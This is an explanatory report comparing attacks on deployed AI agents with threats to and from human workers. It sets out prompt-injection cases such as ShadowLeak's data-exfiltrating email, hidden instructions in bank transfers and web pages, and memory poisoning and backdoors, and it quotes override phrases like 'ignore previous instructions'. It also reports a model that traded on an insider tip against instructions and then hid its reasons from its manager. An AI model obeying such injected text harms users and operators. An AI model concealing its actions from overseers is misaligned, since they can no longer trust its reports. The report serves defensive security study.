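# How deployed AI agents can be compromised, compared with the threats to and from human workers

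## How an AI agent works and how security specialists compare it with an employee

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as produce text. Tools are programs that search a database, send an email, edit a file or pay out money, and the loop lets the model use them one after another until the task is complete. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and look things up on the web. The term has no settled definition, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, gives a working one in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026): a system that uses external tools to carry out goal-directed tasks for a user.

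Like an employee, such an agent reads material from strangers, holds credentials (the passwords and keys that open other systems) and acts for whoever runs it. Organisations have long experience of employees who believe a liar, join a firm while secretly working for someone else, or rely on a dishonest supplier. In 2025 and 2026, several security specialists asked how much of that experience applies to agents.

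### The agent loop

Suppose a company that sells household goods by post puts an agent in charge of its customer emails and lets it issue refunds. A customer writes that a lamp arrived cracked, attaches a photograph and asks for a refund.

The company has already given the agent standing instructions to be polite, to refund up to £50 for damaged goods and to pass anything larger to a supervisor. The instructions come with a list of tools, each described briefly in plain language. This agent can look up an order, check a parcel on the courier's website, send an email, issue a refund and save a note.

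When the email comes in, a program around the model, called the harness, assembles a single input: the instructions, the tool descriptions, any saved notes about this customer, the email and the photograph. This input is called the context window, and it includes all the text and images the model receives at one step, whoever wrote them. The term also refers to a size limit. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the company's coding agent, defines the context window as the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model can use in one call, including its output.

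The model then produces an output, which could be a reply to the customer but on the first pass is more likely to be a request, in a fixed format, to run the order-lookup tool with the order number. The model cannot open the order database itself, so the harness reads the request, runs the tool with the company's credentials and adds the result to the context window. Here the result is an order for one lamp, which cost £38 and was delivered on Tuesday. The model runs again on the longer input. It may output requests for the courier's record, then for a refund of £38, then for an email to the customer.

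*SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes this cycle as plan, select tool, execute, update state. The cycle repeats until the agent reaches the goal, uses up its budget or refuses. OpenAI notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in response to one request, and the prompt lengthens as the conversation grows.

Before it finishes, the agent may save a note, for instance that this customer prefers refunds to replacements. Such notes are its memory, and without them it would handle each email with no knowledge of earlier ones. A note that the agent saves today becomes part of its input next month.

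### Where an outsider can write

The inbox is the obvious way in. There are several others.

| Part of the loop | What an outsider could put there | Class of attack |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's email | A line telling the agent to pay a refund nobody is owed | Prompt injection: text from a third party that an agent reads as material and then obeys as an instruction |
| The photograph | A picture of an intact lamp, with small calculated changes that make the model register a crack | Adversarial input: an input altered by calculation so that a model misreads it, often with little visible change |
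| A tool's result, such as the courier's web page | Instructions in the text of the page | Prompt injection |
| The saved notes | A false entry giving one customer a standing right to refunds | Memory poisoning: planting false or hostile entries in the records an agent keeps between sessions or retrieves from |
| The tools and their descriptions | A tampered version of the courier tool | Supply-chain compromise: an attack that arrives through a tool, package, model or service that the operator trusts |
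| The model | Training material that teaches it a hidden habit | Data poisoning, which can leave a backdoor: behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger appears |

Prompt injection appears twice because the harness puts the courier's page into the same context window as the email. The Frontier Model Forum traces the weakness to the lack of clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. A tampered tool is also dangerous, both because its code runs with whatever access the company has given it and because its output goes straight to the model.

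An attack on an agent can take effect long after the attacker plants it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) reviewed 98 sources and recorded, for each of the 284 distinct attacks they extracted, where the attacker inserts something and what sets it off. Of the 57 prompt injections, 52 take effect as soon as the agent processes the attacker's text. By contrast, 31 of the 34 attacks on memory and stored documents lie idle until the agent retrieves the poisoned entry. All 19 backdoor attacks wait for a trigger, though the reviewers acknowledge that this is nearly true by definition. A company that tested its refund agent by sending hostile emails and checking the replies would therefore miss a false note planted in March that costs the company money in June.

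### Attack surface, threat model and confused deputy

The table above roughly maps the agent's attack surface, which is the set of points where an attacker could feed something into a system or draw something out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this surface as multiplying, rather than adding up, as an agent gains tools, memory, credentials, and links to other agents. This is more a figure of speech than a measurement, but it makes sense because additions can interact. The courier tool brings its own flaws, and it also opens a path, which neither tool's maker anticipated, from the courier's web page to the refund tool.

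*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) links an agent's attack surface to design choices. It places agents on seven scales of flexibility: how far the agent relies on outside data, how sensitive its access is, who sets its workflow, what actions it can take, which tools it can use, how long it remembers, and how rich its user interface is. More flexibility generally means more exposure. The refund agent is near the exposed end of several scales because it reads whatever strangers send, keeps notes between sessions and moves money.

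A threat model states which attackers the defender expects, what they can reach and what they want. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe five kinds of adversary. For the refund agent, these would be a stranger who writes to it, someone who controls a page or document it will fetch, someone who tampers with a component before the company installs it, a staff member who can edit the agent's instructions, and an outside service, such as the courier's, that an attacker has compromised.

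They also propose a way to measure how far an attacker has to travel. Draw the system as a graph, with a node for each stage and an arrow wherever one stage can influence the next. Let U be the set of untrusted inputs and Π the set of privileged actions. The privilege-escalation distance is then

PED = min dist(u, π), over all u in U and all π in Π,

that is, the fewest arrows between anything a stranger can write and anything only the company should be able to do. In the refund agent the path runs email → context window → model output → refund tool, which gives a distance of 3. A supervisor who must approve each refund makes it 4. By default every arrow counts as one, so the measure gives the same credit to a supervisor who reads each case and to one who clicks "approve" all afternoon.

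The underlying problem is older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write to any file in its home directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, the operating system let the debugging output overwrite the billing records.

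Hardy concluded that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not keep them apart. A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone leads into using its privileges for a person who lacks them. The refund agent fits this description, because a customer cannot take money from the company's account but can send text to a program that can. However, the user at Tymshare controlled only one file name, whereas a customer can put whole paragraphs into the context window, and any of them may affect which tool the model chooses. Hardy's remedy was a token, called a "capability", that both identifies a file and authorises its use. With it, the compiler would have written debugging output only where the user had the right to write. This remedy depends on the program being able to identify whose request it is carrying out, which is hard when the context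 window mixes text from different sources.

### The agent as an insider

Computer security specialists treat the model as an untrusted component. Dehghantanha and Homayoun regard it as an "untrusted code generator" and tell operators to assume that it may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. No employer could run an office while assuming this about its staff. Personnel security, which manages the risk from an organisation's own people, begins with a decision to trust someone.

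Paul Martin, a former head of the British government's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, and Sarah Mercer, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, applied that second tradition to AI. They first did so in a short commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, and then in a longer article in RUSI's journal, *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025). The article defines an insider as any person who "betrays trust" by acting in ways that could do harm, where trusting someone means giving that person access to things the organisation values. Martin and Mercer argue that the definition covers AI if "person" is replaced with "entity".

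They then describe insiders using eight variables. Five come from Martin's study of human cases: intentionality, external influence, covertness, timing and access. For the comparison with AI, they add vulnerability, physicality and accountability.

Intentionality is the extent to which an insider does harm deliberately, knowing the act is illicit. It is the variable that transfers least well from employees to AI agents. Martin and Mercer equate a language model's intent with its design or its instructions, and allow that something like intent may also emerge without appearing in either. An investigator can look for evidence of what a dishonest clerk knew, but with the refund agent would spend much of the inquiry looking for whoever wrote the text it acted on.

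External influence is how far an insider acts under someone else's manipulation, direction or coercion rather than alone. The most dangerous human insiders are those whom a capable outside party, such as a hostile state, recruits and directs. The agent is more vulnerable than the clerk in one respect, because an outsider may be able to direct it just by giving it text to read.

Martin and Mercer expect AI insiders to be harder to catch than human ones, because they work faster, handle more information and behave in ways that people find strange. However, an agent's actions pass through its harness, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as a natural point for monitoring and logging, and no employer has a comparable record of what a clerk does all day. Martin and Mercer also expect covertness and intentionality to go together, since hiding implies deceit and deceit implies some intent. But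 the harm a deceived agent does can go unnoticed without any such intent. The company may not notice a false refund for weeks, although the agent has concealed nothing.

Timing concerns whether an insider becomes inclined to do harm before or after joining. Most known human insiders turn after joining rather than infiltrating deliberately. An AI system could likewise arrive compromised or go wrong later, through new data, an attacker's interference or what Martin and Mercer call "prompt-rot", the gradual alteration of its instructions by well-meaning developers. Nobody knows which is more common. Martin and Mercer found few recognised cases of AI insiders and observed that no one was actively looking for them, so the proportions among human insiders cannot be assumed to hold for AI.

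Agents tend to have wide access to data because organisations deploy them to process large volumes of it. The refund agent may be able to query every order, for example, while a clerk opens one at a time. Agents and employees can both accumulate permissions they no longer need. Both are also vulnerable to manipulation, though for different reasons. Criminals and hostile states exploit human emotions and habits that psychologists have studied for decades, whereas the ways people manipulate language models are less well understood. Models are easier to test in one respect, because testers can run thousands of automated trials on them, which would exhaust a person.

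AI agents and employees differ on the remaining two variables. Most AI systems can still do little directly in the physical world and must act through something else, in this case a payment system. A clerk who steals can go to prison, but it is unclear whether an AI system can be held responsible for its actions, or who should be instead.

Martin and Mercer acknowledge the risk of ascribing human traits to machines, but defend the comparison as a source of hypotheses. They also apply it to protective measures, from vetting before deployment to monitoring afterwards. They concede that the evidence is weak for humans and weaker for AI.

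A more modest comparison does not involve betrayal. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) likens an agent to a customer-support worker who can hand out refunds and gift cards. The situation involves the employer, the worker and the outsiders who write in, some of whom lie or make threats. The employer expects the worker to be misled now and then, and limits refunds accordingly. The comparison depends on the position the job creates, which is closely similar for a human and an agent, and not on what goes on inside either of them. A companion page, OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, goes further and classes prompt injection as a form of social engineering, which ordinarily means deceiving or pressuring a person into an act that serves the attacker.

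### Deceived, corrupted or merely wrong

The word "insider" can blur three quite different situations.

An outsider can deceive an agent whose model nobody has altered. The refund agent that obeys an instruction in an email resembles a clerk who falls for a confidence trick. Martin and Mercer include such unwitting insiders under intentionality, but "betrays trust" is an odd way to describe someone who was fooled. It fits better to define an insider more broadly, as a trusted person or system that uses legitimate access in a way that could cause harm. Poisoned notes and misleading tool descriptions also count as deception, because they mislead an unaltered model.

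Someone may instead corrupt the model before the company deploys it. The closest human equivalent is an infiltrator who joins the company already planning to harm it.

An agent may also do harm without an attacker. In one of Martin and Mercer's examples, a language model received an inside tip about a lucrative share trade. It acted on the tip, although its instructions made clear that management disapproved of insider trading, and then hid the reason from its manager. The Frontier Model Forum also distinguishes cases where an agent tries to meet an innocent request in a way the user never intended.

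This report covers agents that are deceived or corrupted, rather than those that simply make errors, but the boundary is not perfectly clean because attackers can exploit errors. Language models sometimes invent the names of software packages, and Kim and colleagues describe attackers who register malicious packages under the names that models invent most often. The harm comes from the attacker's package, although the model invents the name without the attacker's involvement. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) sensibly counts a model's departures from its intended behaviour as a security threat only where someone induces them, implants them or could exploit them.

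### How the 2026 surveys divide the attacks

Kim and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's access to the agent when the attack runs. An external attacker can only leave things for the agent to find, such as instructions on a web page, false data or a misleading tool description. A user-level attacker can write directly to the agent, and an internal attacker can reach its model or memory. These categories fit a personal assistant with one user better than they fit the refund agent, whose customers write to it directly, as users do, even though the company regards their emails as material from strangers. Memory poisoning is also hard to classify. Kim and colleagues treat it as an internal attack, which suggests that the attacker has to break into the system, but for Dehghantanha and Homayoun it is enough that the agent has earlier taken in something the attacker wrote.

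Truong-Le and colleagues sort by mechanism, asking what makes the attack work.

| Class | Attacks | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and their interfaces | 70 | 21 |
| Prompt injection | 57 | 38 |
| Add-on skills and the supply chain | 51 | 17 |
| Memory and retrieved documents | 34 | 21 |
| Agents that write code or operate a computer | 24 | 10 |
| Backdoors | 19 | 14 |
| Messages between agents | 18 | 12 |
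| Goals and planning | 11 | 4 |

These figures describe what researchers have written about and don't measure how often each attack happens. They also depend on how one counts. Two coders separately reviewed the sources and listed 280 and 251 attacks, but only 164 of the 367 distinct entries appeared on both lists. The coders assigned 79% of those shared entries to the same class. The classes therefore seem fairly reliable, but the total of 284 seems much less so.

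Baek and colleagues classify 32 families of threats in four ways, by the part of the system affected, the boundary the attack crosses, the security property it violates and the kind of agent on which researchers have tried it. For example, hostile text on the courier's page would cross the boundary between agent and tool, affect the agent's planning and end in an unauthorised payment.

The last set of labels matters most for judging evidence, because a threat can appear in every survey without anyone having tested it on a working agent. Of the 66 studies in their review, Baek and colleagues examined 22 that ran real attacks and released code, data or other materials. Sixteen tested a single agent and six tested several agents together. Most of the work concerned prompt injection, memory poisoning, attacks through tools and attempts to make a model break its safety rules. Much less of it covered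 compromises that last from one session to the next or failures by the people meant to supervise an agent.

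## Prompt injection and its human counterpart, social engineering

An attacker can carry out a prompt injection without breaking into a system, just by putting text where the agent will read it. The closest human equivalent is social engineering, though specialists disagree about how similar the two are.

### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the system, for example by telling a shop's chatbot to disregard its rules. In an indirect injection, the attacker cannot reach the system, so they leave the text in something it will process later. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives an example in the December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A company uses a model to score job applicants' CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore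 its earlier instructions and approve the application. The recruiter sees an ordinary CV, but the model also receives the hidden line.

The refund agent falls between the two, because its customers write to it directly but have no authority to change the refund policy. The courier's web page is a clear case of indirect injection.

Indirect injection can require very little access. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test on the assistant in a Dutch bank's app. Vissers and Van hamme sent a customer €0.02 and wrote instructions in the transfer's description field. When the customer asked the assistant for recent transactions, it fetched the description with the other records, and its answer could then include a personalised phishing message. The customer would have good reason to trust that message because it appeared in the bank's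 own app. Vissers and Van hamme work for Blue41, which sells protection against such attacks, and their test harmed no one.

### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Programmers have met a similar problem with SQL, a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose the household-goods company's website has a box where customers type an order number, and a carelessly written program pastes whatever they type into a database command. A customer who types a fragment of SQL instead of a number can change what the command does, and may be able to read or alter the entire database.

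Parameterised queries solve this. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the customer's text separately as the value for the blank. The database parses the command before it fills in the blank, so nothing an attacker writes can become part of the command. It just compares the hostile text with the order numbers on file and finds no match. According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare, after a decade of breaches pushed developers towards safer defaults.

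A language model has no equivalent of the blank. The whole context window reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, from which the model estimates

P(next token | all the tokens so far).

The system picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. Each calculation uses all the tokens so far, including the company's instructions and the stranger's email, so either can change the result. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports the same diagnosis from Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which ranks prompt injection first among attacks on language-model applications. Fogel said that no mechanism reliably enforces privilege boundaries between the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent retrieves.

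The refund agent, unlike a database, also has to act on what customers write. If someone asks for a replacement lamp to be sent to a different address, a good agent changes the address. A rule that nothing in an email may influence its actions would make it useless. The company wants it to grant the requests that a customer is entitled to make and ignore the others, so it has to judge what each request means.

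David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection. He thinks comparing the two is dangerous because it encourages developers to wait for a fix.

### What training and marking can change

Developers have two main ways to make a model less likely to obey a stranger's text. The first is instruction-hierarchy training, in which the developer shows the model many cases where instructions from different sources conflict and rewards it for following the higher-ranking source. Typically, the developer ranks above the user, and the user ranks above a web page. OpenAI trains its models to distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted ones and to ignore injections.

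This kind of training has had an effect. Early models would often follow a direct instruction edited into a Wikipedia article, and OpenAI reports that newer models are less vulnerable to such simple attempts. To find attacks that its training has missed, OpenAI also trained a second language model to attack the agent in its Atlas browser, as The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* describes. The attacking model drafts an injection, a simulator returns a record of how the agent would reason and act, and the attacking model revises its draft. One attack it found was an email with hidden instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user asked only for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the resignation letter. After OpenAI retrained the agent and strengthened its safeguards, the agent flagged the email and asked the user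 how to proceed.

The second method is to mark untrusted text, for instance with tags added by the harness, to give the model a cue about its source. David C cites a Microsoft finding that marking makes injection harder.

An experiment on real web pages gives some indirect support. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) collected pages containing planted instructions for AI systems, then gave 13 models 100 of these pages to summarise, each in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs when they received the page as plain text, and in 1.1% when they received it as HTML, the code that lays out a web page. The code often shows that a passage is hidden from human readers, which may help the model recognise the attack. However, about a fifth of the HTML runs ended in errors, mostly because the page was too long for the model,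 so some of the apparent resistance was failure to finish. A more compact format that kept the page's structure also gave 1.1%, with few errors, and is better evidence that the cues helped.

Neither method guarantees protection, because both only change how likely the model is to obey an injected instruction. The tags are themselves tokens in the sequence, and the model has only a learned tendency to follow them. Training covers attacks that resemble the examples, but an attacker chooses the wording afterwards and can keep trying. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times.

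A model may recognise an injection and still follow it. In six of the 5,200 runs by Khodayari and colleagues, the model pointed out the planted instruction but complied anyway, and in some of those six it also warned the reader about the page.

No one has proved that prompt injection is a permanent problem. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier on Security, January 2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan call it "unsolvable", but in the next paragraph they write that nobody knows whether an immune language model is possible. The second statement is easier to defend. Companies that sell agents now say similar things. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) tells customers that the problem is not one they can solve and then forget.

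### The email attack of 2025

OpenAI illustrated its March 2026 view of prompt injection with an attack that outside researchers had reported in 2025. Radware, the security company that discovered the attack, gives the fullest account in *ShadowLeak*. The attack targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that reads many sources and writes a report on them. Users could connect it to their Gmail inboxes.

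The attacker's email looks like a routine follow-up to a meeting about a company restructuring. It mentions documents the recipient supposedly asked about and lists some action items, most of them dull and plausible. This invented situation, called a pretext, makes a request seem normal.

The email then tells the recipient's AI assistant that it has full authorisation to look up employee records for a compliance process. Nobody has given the assistant this authorisation, and the email is the only basis for the claim.

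Finally, the attacker asks the assistant to take an employee's name and home address from another message in the inbox and submit them to what the email describes as a compliance system, at an address the attacker controls. To reassure the assistant, the attacker claims that the information is public, and to pressure it, warns that the user's report will otherwise be deficient.

The user only had to ask for research on that day's emails about onboarding new employees. The agent read the attacker's message along with the genuine one from human resources and sent off the details. Nothing appeared on the user's screen, and security software at the user's company could not have detected the transfer because the agent ran on OpenAI's computers.

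OpenAI states that the attack worked 50% of the time in testing, while Radware reports 100% for its final version. Neither gives the number of trials, and Radware used several variants of the email, so the two figures may be for different versions. Radware told OpenAI about the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August.

In Radware's failed attempts, the agent refused a plain instruction to send personal data to an outside address, and refused again when the researchers presented the transfer as something the user had asked for. The successful version used a pretext, claimed authority and applied pressure, as a good confidence trick does. But persuasive writing explains only part of the result, because Radware also found it "relatively easy" to convince the model that the task was legitimate, and spent much of its effort on getting past restrictions around the agent's browsing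 tool.

A human assistant might well believe the story about the restructuring, but the sentence about authorisation would probably seem strange, because people do not normally learn what their employer permits from a stranger's email. In the agent's context window, that sentence was the same kind of text as the genuine permissions from the user and OpenAI.

### The dispute over the human comparison

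Some companies sell filters that screen incoming text for injections, but to catch emails like the restructuring one, a filter would have to detect that their claims were false, often without the information to do so. OpenAI therefore compares agents with support staff and wants designers to limit the damage a misled agent can do. It also predicts that a "maximally intelligent" model will resist social engineering better than a human worker, but adds that using one will not always be feasible or worth the cost.

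Nobody can test a maximally intelligent model, and the evidence from existing models is mixed. In the web-page experiment, small models followed planted instructions in 4.2% of runs and closed-source commercial models in 0.6%, which suggests that capability helps models resist. But large open models followed them more often than medium-sized ones, in 1.2% of runs compared with 0.6%. Most of the planted text was also crude, so these results are weak evidence of how a model would handle a skilled liar.

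That crudeness does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's account, which described the most effective attacks, and these need not be the most common. A blunt command takes almost no effort to copy onto a website, so it can be common even if it hardly ever works. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the injections on web pages tried to replace the model's task, with very little persuasion. But they searched for 3,963 known phrases, many of them variations on "ignore previous instructions", so they would probably have missed an email like Radware's, which contains no such phrase.

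David C argues from how prompt injection works that the model is an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy had a fix for the confused compiler at Tymshare, but David C argues that no one can fix a language model in the same way. Designers should assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use, ask what the worst result would be, and choose a different technology if that result is intolerable.

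David C's argument makes little use of the comparison with people, but it is compatible with OpenAI's. Employers cannot guarantee that a clerk will never be fooled either, and both arguments support limiting what the deceived party can do. However, OpenAI expects more intelligent models to help a great deal, while David C offers no reason to think that intelligence will create the missing boundary.

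Schneier and Raghavan describe in more detail the defenses that people have and models lack. They imagine a customer at a drive-through restaurant who orders a cheeseburger and then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. No worker would do it. They say people rely on instinct, on what they have learned about whom to trust, and on workplace procedures. People judge what they see and hear by who is asking and what is proper in the situation. They also have what Schneier and Raghavan call an interruption reflex, which makes them stop and think again, or fetch the manager, when something feels wrong.

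They argue that a language model reduces all these layers to similarities between pieces of text. Its developers have trained it to answer when it should admit doubt, and to please whoever is asking. They conclude that current models are far more gullible than people, and mention a Taco Bell ordering system that reportedly crashed when a customer asked for 18,000 cups of water.

Their essay contains no measurements, and some of its claims already look too strong. The better models now usually ignore blunt commands like the cash-drawer request. In the resignation email case, the retrained agent stopped and asked the user, which shows that a model can pause. Schneier and Raghavan allow for this possibility, since they describe the missing reflex as an engineering deficiency and overconfidence as a training choice.

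Agents can be easier to deceive when they lack context. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports an experiment by the security company Zscaler with a fake website that imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text on the site told agents to treat it as authoritative. Of 26 models, two rated the site as legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with. None did when Zscaler supplied the genuine site as a reference. A person who had used DeBank for years would draw on that experience, whereas an agent has only what its training and harness provide.

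The Decoder rejects the comparison altogether, arguing that social engineering exploits human weaknesses such as inattention, trust and haste, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in how language models work. Employers can train people to spot fraud, but only the developer can fix the model. The Decoder argues that OpenAI's comparison shifts responsibility onto users, or at least makes it seem acceptable that agents fall for scams because people do.

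The Decoder has a point about responsibility. OpenAI advises users, among other things, to give agents narrow instructions and to check carefully before confirming an action, which leaves part of the defence to the customer. But attackers can still use pretexts and false authority to exploit a technical flaw, as Radware did. It is also optimistic to assume that training protects people, or that OpenAI has a technical fix available.

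Much of this disagreement comes from treating two kinds of hostile text as one. The first is an instruction that carries no authority, such as an order to refund £50 to a certain account. A clerk would find it absurd, but it works on an agent because nothing reliably separates the company's orders from a stranger's. The second is a false statement, such as a claim that a lamp arrived broken. This would fool a clerk, and also an agent that could perfectly separate instructions from data. The Decoder's objection fits the bare instruction, and OpenAI's comparison fits the false statement. Radware's email combined the two: it used a false statement about who had authorised what to make the instruction seem legitimate.

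### People whose job is to answer strangers

Human defences fail too. For at least ten years from 1994, a man telephoned restaurants and grocery stores in the United States, said he was a police officer, and persuaded managers to strip-search their employees. People reported more than 70 such calls across 30 states, most of them to fast-food restaurants in small towns.

The managers had every advantage on Schneier and Raghavan's list. They knew the normal rules of the workplace, could see the person in front of them, and could have hung up and called the police station. The caller overcame these advantages by claiming authority and keeping them talking for a long time. Schneier and Raghavan cite the case and explain that successful fraudsters often change the victim's idea of what is going on gradually. The reports don't show how often such calls succeeded, because managers who hung up at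 once may never have told anyone.

The scam did take more effort per target than a reusable prompt injection. The caller had to find a manager, keep the conversation going and adapt to what he heard, and he could deceive only one restaurant at a time. Someone who has written a successful injection can send the same paragraph to thousands of agents, and if those agents run on the same model, it may work on many of them.

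A fraud at luxury hotels is closer to the refund agent's situation. Schneier summarises it in a November 2026 post (Schneier on Security, *Entries Tagged "fraud"*). The attackers used a fake booking request to get into a hotel's reservations inbox, where they copied genuine refund requests and got fraudulent ones approved.

Standard security training tells staff not to click on links from strangers, but as Schneier points out, that advice is useless to someone whose job is answering strangers' emails. The hotels' guest-first culture made things worse by penalising staff who hesitated. Responsibility for security was split between the hotel's owner, its operator and the brand, which left nobody accountable and made it convenient to blame the staff.

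An AI agent in that reservations office would have been vulnerable to the same fraud. The attackers had modelled the false refund requests on real ones, so the requests looked genuine and did not need a hidden instruction to work. Better separation of instructions from data would not have exposed them, but calling the guest on a known number might have.

Criminals have also begun to target people and AI agents with the same email. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, describes emails that the company Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. They carried invoices for about $88,000, impersonated the recipient company's chief executive or co-founder, and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. Most went to financial controllers. The emails also contained an invisible instruction for any AI agent that summarised or acted on the controller's email. Combining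 false urgency with a hidden instruction suggests that the senders thought people and AI agents needed different techniques.

### What monitoring found in 2026

Several organisations have looked for prompt injection outside the laboratory. Most count attempts, which can range from jokes to theft.

Khodayari and colleagues made the broadest count in their web-page study. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, mainly in an October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines. They confirmed about 15,400 injections on 11,700 pages. Fewer than one in 100,000 pages in the Common Crawl sample contained an injection. They then sorted the injections by apparent purpose, giving some more than one label.

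| Apparent purpose | Injections | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | Requests for random numbers or nonsense |
| Protecting data | 4,093 | Orders not to reuse personal or copyrighted material |
| Identifying AI bots | 3,096 | Requests that make a bot give itself away |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Orders to drop the current task, with no evident aim |
| Manipulating reputation | 1,521 | Demands for praise, citations or good reviews |
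| Stealing data | 13 | Requests for secrets or for the system's own instructions |

Much of this comes from conflict between website operators and the people who run programs that copy their sites' contents. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had planted about 80% of the injections on their own sites. Across the whole collection, about 87% were invisible to human visitors. The 13 attempts at theft are a tiny share, but they targeted systems such as customer-support agents, which may have access to customers' data and payments.

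Google had similar results when it scanned Common Crawl for an April 2026 report. It found pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, and notices meant to keep AI systems away. A few pages tried to extract data or make an agent delete the user's files, but these looked like experiments by individual website authors. The malicious category grew 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google expects attacks to become larger and more sophisticated, because agents are now more valuable targets and automation has made attacks cheaper.

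The security company Forcepoint saw more organisation. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, it found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of shared tools, though neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Khodayari and colleagues also found heavy reuse, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of their cases. But attackers could produce the same pattern simply by copying well-known phrases.

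The security company Check Point reported a much steeper rise. According to its July report, cited in SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026), detections of indirect injection grew about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of all the prompts the company observed. This figure can't be compared directly with Google's 32%, because Google counted pages on the public web and Check Point counted prompts. Detections also need checking, since Google's early searches mostly found articles and teaching material about prompt injection, which it had to filter out before counting.

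All these scans miss some injections. Common Crawl leaves out most social media, anything behind a login, and private email, where Radware's attack and the invoice fraud took place. A website can also show an injection only to AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else. The scans would also count a prank that no agent ever read.

Individual campaigns give clearer evidence of criminal intent. In one that Mascellino reports, attackers built a fake documentation page for programming software and pushed it up the search results. Hidden text told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and directed the payment to the attackers' cryptocurrency wallet. The same site also tried to cheat human programmers. Zscaler tested its own agent on the page with 26 models, and four of them made the payment. This test doesn't show how many real users lost money.

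In December 2026 Alibaba Cloud, a large supplier, admitted sending such text to agents. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a developer was using an agent with the company's official command-line tool when ordinary queries began to return errors. Some replies contained a long request in English for the agent to provide the user's login name and email address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's own instructions. Alibaba Cloud described this as a measure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests, and promised to stop returning such prompts. But the developer could produce the response with a single request. He supplied none of the information, and The Hacker News found no sign that any agent had done so. Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any.

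The developer had checked the connection, which had a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain. Office workers make a similar check when they confirm that an email comes from a supplier. Here the sender was genuine but still requested information that the task did not need.

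## How often agents and employees are deceived

Scans of the web count how often people attempt prompt injection. To measure how often it works, researchers and developers attack agents, usually in a mock inbox, website or coding project, and publish the success rate. The closest figures for people come from organisations that send their own staff fake phishing emails, which imitate real attempts to get the reader to click a harmful link or give up a password. Both sets of figures depend heavily on how hard the attacker tried.

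### What an attack success rate counts

Suppose a tester builds 40 mock inboxes for the refund agent, each with a different fraud for the attacker to attempt, and sends 200 hostile emails to each. The tester could report the share of the 8,000 emails that worked, or the share of the 40 inboxes in which at least one email worked. Both are called the attack success rate, and they can differ greatly.

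Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on its tests of Claude Fable 5.1, a language model released in September, contains an extreme case. When the agent operated a computer through its screen, two of the attacker's 2,800 attempts succeeded, or 0.07%. But the attempts covered only 14 scenarios, and the two successes came in different ones, so the attacker succeeded at least once in 14% of the scenarios.

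The tester also has to choose between fixed and adaptive attacks. A fixed test reuses a list of existing attacks. This takes little effort and subjects every model to the same attacks, but a model can resist familiar attacks and still fall for a new one. An adaptive attacker watches how the target responds and revises the attack, as a real criminal with enough time would.

Finally, the tester can attack the model alone or together with its safeguards. Anthropic uses programs called probes to inspect each tool result for injected instructions before the model acts on it. Its "auto mode" adds another program that blocks tool calls that look dangerous, so an attack must get past both. A customer mainly needs to know how the model and safeguards perform together, but the result for the model alone shows how much the customer is relying on the safeguards.

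### One attempt and many

Someone who emails the refund agent once and fails can email again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

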